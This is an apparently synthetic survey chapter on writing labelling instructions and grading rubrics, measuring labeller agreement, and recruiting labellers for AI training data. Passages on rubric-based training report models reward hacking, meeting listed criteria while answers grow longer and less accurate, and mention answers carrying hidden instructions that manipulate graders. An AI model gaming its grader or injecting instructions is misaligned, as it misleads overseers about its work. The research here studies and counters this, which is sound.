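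On the other hand, labellers who know the consequences of a label may let those consequences affect their choice. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) propose giving labellers the rules but not the classes. The labeller picks every rule that fits a text, and a table hidden from the labeller converts those rules into "sexist" or "not sexist". They argue that this keeps labellers to the rules, but it may also change the labels, as hiding the rule did in the experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues.

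A reasonable compromise is to tell labellers what the labels are for but withhold anything that could bias them towards one result. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) did this with recorded conversations between customers and an AI agent. The two labellers saw the company policy and the full conversation, but not which model had produced it or how automatic graders had scored it.

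### The pilot and the calibration session

A pilot tests the instructions. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) states that the pilot's purpose is to find out whether people can apply the rules, which labels cause the most disagreement and which rules need more work, rather than to generate usable data. Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting with a small random sample, which shows how often the instructions give a clear answer, and then adding difficult items to find more gaps.

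In *SafeTutors*, most labellers worked through 30 pilot items alone and then discussed their disagreements as a group. They could start the main task only after matching at least 80% of the reference labels.

In a calibration session, labellers and the developer go through hard items until they apply the standard alike. Markov and colleagues report that OpenAI held these sessions regularly for its moderation system, reviewing ambiguous cases and items on which outside labellers and OpenAI's own auditors had disagreed. The team then used what it learned to rewrite the instructions with clearer definitions and many more borderline examples.

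Some teams agree on how to read unclear instructions but don't rewrite them. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three labellers scored the same five recordings, then met with a moderator and agreed on how to read the unclear parts of the scoring guide. The team took informal notes but left the guide unchanged. This may be fine if the same three people finish the job together, but a labeller who joined later would receive a guide that didn't include the interpretations the others had agreed on.

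*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that if labellers need training beyond the written guidelines, the guidelines are deficient and should include whatever the training taught. *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), in which labellers listened for emotion in the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease, is a partial counterexample. Experienced labellers compared each remark with the speaker's usual way of talking, whereas a new recruit reported relying 90% on the guidelines. The study concludes that calibration sessions also develop shared intuitions. The instructions could still include some of this, such as a rule to compare each remark with the speaker's normal pitch and speed, with recordings as examples.

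### One instruction in two drafts

Suppose a developer wants a filter for threatening comments. The first draft reads: "Mark a comment 'violating' if it threatens someone. Otherwise mark it 'fine'." Two labellers try it and disagree about several comments, so the developer writes a second draft:

"Mark a comment 'violating' if the writer threatens to hurt a person or wishes that somebody else would. Mark it 'fine' if the writer is only reporting a threat. If you can't tell whether a threat is serious, mark it 'fine'."

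| Comment | First draft | Second draft | Effect of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hope someone breaks his legs." | Split | Both "violating" | Removes the disagreement |
| "He told me he'd burn my house down." | Split | Both "fine" | Removes the disagreement |
| "You're dead, mate." | Split | Both "fine" | Hides the disagreement |
| "Someone should torch that office." | Both "violating" | Both "violating" | Leaves a hidden disagreement in place |

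The first two comments exposed questions about wishes and reported threats that the developer hadn't answered. The new draft answers them, so the labellers can now give the same label for the same reason.

One labeller still thinks the third comment is a joke between friends, and the other still suspects a real threat. They give the same label only because they are following the draft's rule for unclear cases. Agreement goes up, and the filter learns that "You're dead, mate" is harmless. Nakamura and colleagues warn that a rule like this, which puts every unclear case into one category, can raise agreement while making the labels less valid. It would be better to show labellers the rest of the conversation and let them answer "can't tell". If the developer still wants to leave unclear threats up, it can convert those answers to "fine" afterwards and will know how many there were.

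Both labellers marked the fourth comment "violating", but for different reasons. One did so because people work in the office. The other thinks arson should count whether or not anybody is inside, which neither draft settles. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that agreement on a label can conceal differences like this, and their remedy is to have labellers record which rule they applied. That adds time to every item, so a team might require it only during the pilot.

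### Measuring agreement again

Several studies have measured agreement before and after a revision, and the results are encouraging but hard to compare. In *DementiaBank-Emotion*, kappa rose from 0.094 on the first batch to 0.313 on the next, after a calibration workshop, though 0.313 is still low. Using a new batch for the second measurement makes the improvement more credible, but that batch may also have been easier.

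Nakamura and colleagues got a larger improvement by rewriting the instructions for one task to include clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement between three labellers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two labellers. However, the labellers were the researchers themselves, and they labelled the same texts both times.

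Im's study shows why a team should look at more than one measure of agreement. Two labellers judged whether an AI agent had followed company policy in 120 conversations, and they agreed on 65%. They then met once and decided that an agent had complied if it corrected its own mistake before the conversation ended. When they relabelled the same conversations, agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, fell from 0.317 to 0.306.

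The published figures imply that in the first round one labeller judged most conversations compliant and the other judged most of them non-compliant. In the second round, each judged at least 69% compliant, so they would match more often by chance (about 63% of the time, up from 49%). The meeting had brought a strict labeller and a lenient one closer together. Im also reports that Gwet's coefficient, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. That rise should not do much to reassure a developer who mainly needs to catch violations, because both labellers marked only 13 of the 44 conversations that at least one of them still marked non-compliant.

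Chang and colleagues turned calibration into a packet for new labellers. It contained a training guide, 90 example pairs with earlier labellers' answers and written reasons, and a blind test of 30 new pairs, more than half of them disputed. Two newly trained labellers reached a kappa of 0.519 with each other on the test, about the same as the earlier experts had reached on a broader sample.

The two labellers' kappa with the reference labels was only 0.038 and 0.008. The reference labels followed an earlier, looser instruction to mark a pair of paragraphs as unrelated only if their subjects were clearly different. The new instructions required both paragraphs to concern the same policy to count as related. A manager who required 80% agreement with the reference labels would have rejected both labellers for following the current instructions. A team therefore needs to check that reference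 labels follow the latest draft of the instructions before using them as an entry test.

### When to stop

*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) advises that two rounds of labelling are usually enough. It calls a kappa of 0.6 acceptable but generally recommends at least 0.8. However, kappa depends on how common each label is, and some tasks may never reach these thresholds. For example, Chang and colleagues' trained experts could not have started labelling if a kappa of 0.8 had been required.

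Nakamura and colleagues suggest revising the instructions until further clarification no longer resolves disagreements. This is a better rule because it separates gaps in the instructions from items that remain ambiguous even with clear instructions. But a team may keep revising until it gets the level of agreement it wants. Im avoided this by deciding in advance to hold one meeting and one repeat round, then adjudicating the remaining disagreements.

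A team could set a maximum number of pilot rounds and stop earlier if a fresh sample produces no new kind of disagreement that a rule could fix. If labellers still can't tell two categories apart, the team can merge them or keep several labels per item. Changing the instructions after production has begun costs more because it can make finished labels out of date.

### Language models as editors

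In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* described a quick way to test a draft policy. Experts label a small set of examples, GPT-4 labels the same examples from the written policy without seeing their answers, and the experts ask it to explain any differences. They then clarify the policy and repeat. OpenAI wrote that this cut the time needed to develop content policies from months to hours. Because the model has no access to the team's discussions, its labels may reveal rules that the experts never wrote down.

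Newer tools also propose the missing rules. With *Co-DETECT* (2025), a language model labels 500 to 1,000 texts and suggests a rule wherever its label is uncertain. A second model groups similar suggestions, and an expert accepts, edits or rejects them. Three users checked 41 texts and found that the suggested descriptions fitted 33 of them. Ten people tried the tool, including five of the paper's co-authors, and four of the ten worried that it might miss cases.

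How much revising the instructions helps depends on the first draft. *Co-DETECT* tested its revised instructions by giving them to GPT-4.1 and measuring F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed items and false alarms. F1 rose from 0.03 to 0.33 for positive emotions, because the first draft left out many of them. The gains on two other tasks were 0.04 and 0.02.

In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) started from detailed guidelines that people had written for marking diseases, chemicals and other terms in medical abstracts. They had models label 10 documents, compare the results with reference labels, find the most common type of error and add a rule to prevent it. On 100 fresh documents, the revisions raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas giving the models the original guidelines had raised it by 0.02 to 0.27. Some new rules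 also caused false alarms, and the researchers acknowledge that 10 documents may not contain all the important problems. Still, a round of revision on one dataset cost only about $2 with GPT-5 and 25 cents with Gemini.

*Automating Annotation Guideline Improvements using LLMs* (Bibal, Gerlek and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger improvement. In its case study of a single set of guidelines for marking names in text, agreement rose from 0.593 to 0.84 after language models helped to improve the guidelines.

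Models can also help a team choose which items to discuss. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models label texts from 14 political science studies. They measured the models' disagreement on each text as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes", so it is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies where people agreed most, disagreement among the models averaged 0.075 for texts on which three human labellers were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that divided them. A team can therefore run several models over a large sample and send people the texts the models disagree on. This won't find texts that all the models misread in the same way, so some of the texts people review should still be chosen at random.

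Noticing that the categories are faulty is a different skill from labelling accurately. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested 73 people and more than 40 model configurations on whether "they" was singular or plural in 174 passages from Reddit. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the human majority. But the human labellers' reasoning about the passages they disagreed on revealed inconsistencies in the categories, which the researchers could then correct.

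## Writing grading criteria for expert and open-ended work

One set of labelling instructions can cover thousands of comments or photographs, but a financial memo or an answer to a patient usually needs its own criteria, because what makes one memo good may be irrelevant to the next. Developers therefore pay professionals to write a rubric for each task.

Expert and open-ended work has no automatic test. A model can learn to code by trial and error because a computer can run a program to see whether it works, but a memo can't be checked that way. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese republication of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write criteria for judging such work. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in this supply chain. Some write rubrics, some grade the rubrics, and others write an ideal answer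 that meets the criteria or use the criteria to grade a chatbot's attempts. Contractors at Mercor grade financial memos and legal briefs in this way, according to Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*.

A rubric can also be reused to grade any number of answers to the same question, whereas a demonstration provides only one answer. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, who runs Mercor, argues that ways of measuring success are the most valuable data because a model can attempt the problem many times and learn from each score. Mercor sells rubrics, so Foody has an interest in saying this, but the argument is sound as long as the rubric measures the right thing.

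### From criteria to a score

Suppose the owner of a bakery uploads a year of accounts and asks whether to borrow £40,000 for a new oven. An accountant writes four criteria and gives each a weight. The grader then marks each criterion as true or false of an answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical chatbots, turns these marks into a number with the following formula:

score = total weight of the criteria that are true / total of the positive weights

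| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that repayments would exceed the bakery's spare cash in winter | +8 | True | True |
| Suggests a cheaper option, such as leasing | +4 | False | True |
| Sets out the monthly figures in a table | +2 | False | True |
| Invents a figure that is not in the accounts | −8 | False | True |

Answer A scores 8/14, or 0.57. Answer B earns all 14 positive points but loses 8 for the invented figure, so it scores 6/14, or 0.43. The accountant probably wants A to rank above B, since the owner might borrow the money because of the false figure. But if the accountant had given the last criterion a weight of −2, answer B would have scored 12/14, or 0.86, and ranked well above A.

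A reversal like this can do a lot of damage in training. Researchers who train on rubric scores often use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the method converts each answer's score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the group contains only answers A and B, the accountant's original weights give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, and the bad weight swaps them. The bad weight would therefore train the model to invent figures as strongly as the original weights would have trained it not to.

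### How experts agree on the criteria

HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in law and finance. They recruited 182 professionals, who produced 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 per task. The professionals based the tasks on questions they or their clients would really ask. For about 30% of tasks, they held a multi-turn conversation with a chatbot and wrote the rubric for its last answer.

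Each criterion had to be accurate, test only one thing, contain all the information a grader would need, and be a true-or-false statement that most readers would agree on. Together, the criteria had to cover everything that mattered without counting anything twice.

To choose a weight, an expert first picked one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. This makes careless weights less likely. In the bakery example, an accountant would have to class the invented figure as a slight flaw, the same level as irrelevant tangents, before giving it a weight of −2.

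A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and software checked the criteria against the rules. Independent experts then judged 93.9% of the criteria to be justified. But it is easier to agree that a criterion is sensible than to agree on whether an answer meets it. When two experts graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, their kappa was 0.59. Two model graders, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.60, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. Their result supports using a model in place of a second expert, but the experts themselves often disagreed about the same answer.

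In other projects, experts settle more of the standard before anyone writes individual rubrics. For *LexRubric* (2026), a set of legal tasks with 12,337 criteria, experts first agreed on common standards, and three different experts then worked on each task in turn. In *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), one finance expert drafted each rubric and another tried it on all six tasks it covered, so they could fix gaps before testing any models. The whole set took about 1,200 person-hours, or roughly ten per task, including preparing case files and reference answers.

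There is some evidence that a rubric is worth this effort. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), the correlation between a model grader's scores and experts' scores rose from 0.20 without the rubric to 0.63 with it. The comparison may overstate the rubric's benefit, because someone without financial expertise wrote the scoring prompt.

### Training on rubric scores

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether rubrics could also be used to train a model. They had GPT-4o turn the reference answer to each of about 20,000 medical questions into a rubric, with an average of 7.5 criteria. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and the researchers used the grades to train the small model with GRPO.

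The best model trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on plain marks out of ten. Its grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, instead of adding up weighted marks for each criterion. A single list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what each question required.

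A smaller experiment, on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, compared ways of producing the training signal.

| Training signal | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

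The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model-written ones based on reference answers, even though the test also used physicians' rubrics from HealthBench, which should have given them an advantage. This suggests that the expert's knowledge matters more than who words the criteria. A developer might therefore pay an expert to write a good answer and have a model turn it into a rubric.

Other evidence on model-written rubrics is mixed. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three financial analysts compared machine-written and expert rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which, and mostly preferred the machine-written ones. Their preference doesn't show which rubrics would grade answers better. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) tested this more directly by using rubrics to rank medical notes. In the last three of its seven experiments, rankings from model-written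 rubrics matched individual clinicians' rankings at least as well as the clinicians matched each other.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys less favourable results for model-written rubrics. In one study of 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, replacing them with human-written rubrics improved graders' accuracy by an average of 27%. In another, carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy to 42.9%, from 55.6% with no rubric. An expert should probably review model-written rubrics before anyone trains on them.

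Gunjal and colleagues' other results complicate the lesson of the bakery example. Removing the criteria's importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the negative criteria left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. So broad coverage seemed to help, while weights and penalties made little difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the models wrote poor negative criteria, because it takes experience to foresee the mistakes that matter.

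GPT-4o-mini graded the experiment's answers in both training and testing, so some of the improvement could have come from the model learning what this particular grader would accept.

### Satisfying the list without serving its purpose

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can happen. They trained models on automatically generated medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then regraded the answers.

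The researchers looked at criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. The three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of these marks at the start of the medical training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36% of these cases, they accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35% they treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated, and in 29% they accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The first mistake is a good reason to test only one thing per criterion, a rule that even experts can find hard to follow. For example, one sample criterion in PRBench gives ten points for naming all four steps in a list. Separate criteria would let the grader check each step individually.

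A stronger grader does not help if the rubric leaves out something important. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, a panel of three judges compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

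Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause may be that rubrics mostly list things to include. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact or disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. This is understandable, because an expert can list the facts a good answer needs much more easily than they can list all the ways an answer can mislead. During training, the answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

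The evidence is correlational, and AI models did all the judging. The rubrics were also machine-made, but the physicians' criteria in HealthBench have a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76.1% of the weight on things an answer should include. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) shows the practical effect by comparing HealthBench scores for medical answers with scores for copies containing inserted errors. The graders separated the originals from the copies with an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Graders have no reason to deduct points for a false statement if no criterion in the rubric covers it.

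Developers can address this problem by adding criteria that penalise known failures, although somebody has to write them. Chen and colleagues describe a method that counts an answer's errors instead of using a list of desired features, which suits tasks with many acceptable answers. It is also sensible to have judges occasionally compare the trained and original models without the rubric, since that is how Mahmoud and colleagues discovered the decline.

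In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics in the usual way. The training grader's score for the model's answers to HealthBench's hardest questions kept rising, to 72%, but a stronger grader's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. To counter this, they ignored a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The grader applied the same remaining criteria to all answers to a prompt, so their scores were still comparable, but a single trick no longer earned points every time.

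Between steps 400 and 600, ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. However, ordinary training had peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%, so stopping it at its peak would have helped more. That peak is hard to find because the stronger grader cost about 20 times as much as the training grader.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal that uses only the probabilities the model assigns to words. They measure how much the model's answers to a prompt differ from its answers when it is also given the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

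Some answers contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate the grader. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites tests in which such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average.

### Experts who disagree about the criteria

Experts can still disagree when they grade with a rubric. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), the physicians who graded HealthBench answers disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The paper cites a suggestion that criteria based on expert opinion may cause more disagreement than criteria based on published clinical guidelines. Where a guideline exists, the rubric could cite it and its version so that graders don't have to rely on their own views of good practice.

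For some tasks, comparing answers may work better than scoring them. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys assessed AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had deliberately produced the answers at three levels of quality. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for the attorneys' preference comparisons and 0.15 for their rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

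The gap is large, but the test favoured comparisons. *SoK* points out that the better answers were better in every respect, whereas real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting that. Nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers beforehand, either. *SoK* also cites a study of US law exams in which a model that used the rubric to compare answers did as well as one that scored each answer separately. Comparing answers this way keeps the experts' criteria without relying entirely on a sum of points.

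Comparisons also suit qualities that experts recognise but can't easily put into words. When the interviewer suggested that a rubric can't capture taste, Foody replied that people with good taste could choose between pairs of answers until the model learned their preferences. He also said he wants some disagreement among expert poets, because too much consensus would miss unusual cases. A developer who wants this is partly running what Röttger and colleagues call a descriptive project, and should not treat every disagreement as a fault in the rubric.

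Small edits can help when the wording is at fault. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites research in which human and model graders agreed more when the rubric included examples and context, and when the model graded each criterion separately. More complex rubrics reduced agreement. The paper also describes a method that brought scores closer to human reference labels by removing criteria on which graders often differ. In its own experiment, however, rewording rubrics without using any human labels made model graders agree more with each other but not with people. A team that edits a rubric therefore needs to check the new version against some expert-graded answers.

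### Criteria that no longer distinguish answers

As a model improves, more of its answers meet the same criteria. Suppose every answer to the bakery owner now points out the winter shortfall, suggests leasing and avoids invented figures. Those criteria add the same amount to every score, and GRPO subtracts the average, so they have no effect on training. If the only difference is whether an answer includes a table, that criterion determines which answers training reinforces, even though it is worth only two points. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse because it enlarges small differences.

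The best answers can be the hardest to grade. In *Autorubric* (2026), two model graders checked research reports from three AI systems. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65 on the weakest system's reports and 0.40 on the strongest system's, falling to 0.31 on the most important criteria. Kappa tends to fall when almost every criterion is met, so these figures may exaggerate the problem, but they suggest that a rubric can become less reliable as the remaining differences become subtle.

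One remedy is to rewrite the criteria during training. Chen and colleagues describe OnlineRubrics, which compares answers from the current model with answers from a reference model and writes new criteria from the differences. DR Tulu adds criteria for newly found knowledge and new ways of cheating, and removes criteria on which answers score about the same. These methods keep the rubric up to date, but a model writes the new criteria, so the final model may have learned from criteria that no expert approved.

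Changing the weights is simpler, but it has not always worked. One method gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. In Yang and colleagues' dropout experiments, this method scored below ordinary training, possibly because it gave more weight to the criteria that the model could exploit.

Dzieza reports that AI companies sometimes want rubrics only for problems their models can't yet solve, so the professionals writing them must first find a question the model gets wrong. Old criteria can still be useful alongside the new ones. A criterion against invented figures has no effect on training while every answer meets it, but if the model starts inventing figures again, answers containing them will score lower and training will correct the problem.

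## Recruiting and qualifying labellers

Even with good instructions, labelling has to be done by people who understand the material and work carefully. Developers have many people to choose from. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week, and Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, according to 凤凰网's republication of Dzieza's feature. Vendors advertise for chefs, archivists, private detectives and, in one case, an expert in the humour of young North American teenagers. The developer has to decide which kind of labeller a task needs, and then find out which applicants can do it.

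### Four pools of labellers

| Pool | Tasks that justify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open crowd: anyone who joins a marketplace such as Mechanical Turk | Tasks that need only common knowledge, and surveys of opinion | Some workers rush, cheat or use bots |
| In-house team: the developer's own trained staff | Reference labels, pilots, and data that can't leave the organisation | There are few of them, and they may share the same assumptions |
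| Vendor staff: people whom a company trains and manages | Large volumes of work that takes training but no profession, such as outlining objects in video | The developer sees little of who does the work |
| Credentialled professionals, such as doctors and lawyers | Answers that only somebody in the field can check | They are scarce and expensive |

Professionals can cost far more than other labellers. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, paid $250 an hour for experts in mathematics and 30 other subjects. Labellers with credentials don't always have a current job in their field. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and people who have just finished advanced degrees.

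A simpler question can sometimes make an expert unnecessary. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral thesis, describes projects in which researchers asked people whether two fish looked alike instead of asking them to name the species. It also cites a study of occupation coding (sorting job descriptions into standard categories) in which laypeople and experts reached similar levels of agreement. A redesign like this is worth trying in the pilot before the team pays professional rates, provided it checks the results against some expert labels.

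### Comparisons on the same task

Beck notes that there are few systematic comparisons between pools. In one of the larger ones, *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), four labelling companies and Mechanical Turk workers outlined surgical instruments in the same images from keyhole operations. The companies supplied 216 labellers and 34 reviewers, and 708 people took part through Mechanical Turk.

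The researchers filtered Mechanical Turk workers more strictly than usual, requiring more than 5,000 completed tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 98%. About 20% of the images these workers labelled were still spam, meaning deliberately poor work done for the payment. The companies produced no spam, and their share of images without a severe error, such as a missed instrument, was more than twice as high.

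The companies also charged less, between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the same images cost on Mechanical Turk, even though their price included reviewers. Rädsch and colleagues paid the crowd at rates that earlier research recommends as fair, so the difference would have been smaller for a client who paid the crowd less. The result may not apply to tasks that take a few seconds and need no training. But it suggests that testing labellers on the task itself is much better than relying on their good record on other clients' tasks.

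The researchers could tell which pool outlined an instrument better because an instrument has an edge. It is harder to tell which pool is better at preference comparisons. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and the experts gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie.

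Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so some of the gap between crowdworkers and experts would probably also appear between two pairs of experts.

Jha also compared the in-house team that created MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, with the outside experts it recruited. Both groups had judged some of the same answers. On 246 items where each group was unanimous within itself, the two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

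Despite these differences, both pools produced the same order when Jha used their labels to rank six models. Rankings average over many judgements, so individual differences can cancel out. Jha estimates that changing the pool would alter the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time, since the models would be closer together. A reward model learns from each pair separately, so it seems likely to learn the differences between pools, although Jha did not test this.

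None of these figures shows whether the crowd or the experts judged better. A developer needs labellers who can spot a mistake in an answer about tax if users will rely on it, but an accountant is no better than anyone else at judging which of two birthday messages people would rather receive.

### The InstructGPT screening

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues published an unusually detailed account of how they chose InstructGPT's labellers. They wanted people who would notice harmful content and understand what might upset different groups. They kept the team to about 40 contractors, partly because a small group is easier to talk to, and judged candidates on four criteria.

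**Flagging sensitive text.** The researchers went through a set of prompts and answers and marked any that could provoke strong negative feelings as sensitive, for instance because they were violent or political. They then measured how often each candidate agreed with their labels, with a flexible cut-off of 75%.

**Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. The cut-off was again about 75%. This was demanding, because researchers on an earlier project on summaries had agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If InstructGPT's researchers were no more consistent, a candidate who judged as well as they did would have missed the cut-off about half the time.

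The researchers wrote a few prompts that needed a tactful reply, rated each candidate's answers from 1 to 7, and looked for an average of about 6. This was the only criterion that tested whether candidates could write demonstrations.

**Knowing different groups.** Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The team wanted its labellers to cover a broad range between them, but for legal reasons could not hire people by demographic group. This criterion relied on candidates' own assessments and made the final selection partly subjective.

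Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them. Members of this group agreed with each other on 77.3% of comparisons, against 72.6% for the screened labellers, so there is no evidence here that the test selected more consistent labellers. The lower agreement doesn't mean that screening made the labels worse, because people who notice more problems in an answer may also have more to disagree about.

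### Entry requirements since 2025

The vendor Centific needed people to mark personal information, such as passport and bank account numbers, in texts from places including Poland, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Candidates had to score at least 85% on a qualification test before starting the main work, according to *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025).

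For this task, labellers had to be fluent and also know things like what a Polish passport number looks like, or that a PAN in India serves as a tax number. A missed number can expose somebody's private data, which justifies a high pass mark. Meena and colleagues also put labellers through a separate training phase of about 300 to 1,200 tasks for each language and country, and reviewers kept checking their work afterwards.

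NVIDIA, the chipmaker, set credential requirements for labellers working on HelpSteer3, a public collection of human feedback. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 6,400 labellers from 77 countries and regions compared pairs of chatbot answers. Labellers needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics answers, and work experience in software engineering to judge code. Those in the multilingual pool had to be fluent in the relevant language. A companion paper, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), adds that an undergraduate degree could satisfy the science requirement. The requirements for judging answers to general questions were lower.

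Wang and colleagues report high agreement in every pool. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions. They credit this partly to strict recruitment, but the figures can't confirm it. Agreement was just as high in the general pool, which had looser entry requirements, although its questions may have been easier. The team also removed outlying labels and the pairs with the largest disagreements before calculating kappa, which would raise the figure for any pool.

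The choice of vendor may also have affected the labels. The labellers whom Scale AI recruited and managed for general questions, science and code tended to call one answer clearly better. A second vendor, Translated, ran the multilingual pool, whose labellers more often called an answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two vendors trained people differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have produced answers that were closer in quality. A developer who uses two vendors could check whether they label differently by giving both the same items during the pilot.

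Some vendors now use AI to interview candidates. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, describes Mercor's system as a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent. The agent reviews the candidate's CV, asks about their skills and follows up on their answers to assess their reasoning, clarity and knowledge of the field. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times. For some roles, they must also complete a written exercise analysing chatbot answers with a rubric. Successful candidates go through identity and background checks.

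The process can be much shorter for general work. In October 2026, Mercor asked applicants for its *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* job to have a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and then complete a brief paid assessment. One worker told Dzieza about an interview with "Melvin", a faceless male voice that seemed to have read her CV and asked specific questions about it. She found the interview odd but fairly pleasant.

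The paid assessment is probably more useful than the interview for choosing labellers. An interview can reveal whether someone knows a field and can explain their reasoning, but not how carefully they will apply another person's rubric when they are tired. Mercor could check this by comparing candidates' interview scores with the accuracy of their later work.

Mercor also reuses assessment results, so a doctor who passes a test of diagnostic reasoning doesn't have to repeat it for the next medical project. This saves time, and medical knowledge carries over between projects. Each project still needs a short test of its own labelling standard, because being familiar with one standard doesn't mean a doctor knows another.

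### What a short test can tell

Any test can pass a weak candidate or fail a strong one by luck. Take a test of 20 items with a pass mark of 16. If a candidate gets a proportion p of such items right in the long run, the probability of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k = 16 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 20. A candidate who is right 70% of the time passes about 24% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time passes about 96% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other tests.

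| Test | Right 70% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items, pass mark 16 | 24% | 63% | 96% |
| 20 items, pass mark 17 | 11% | 41% | 87% |
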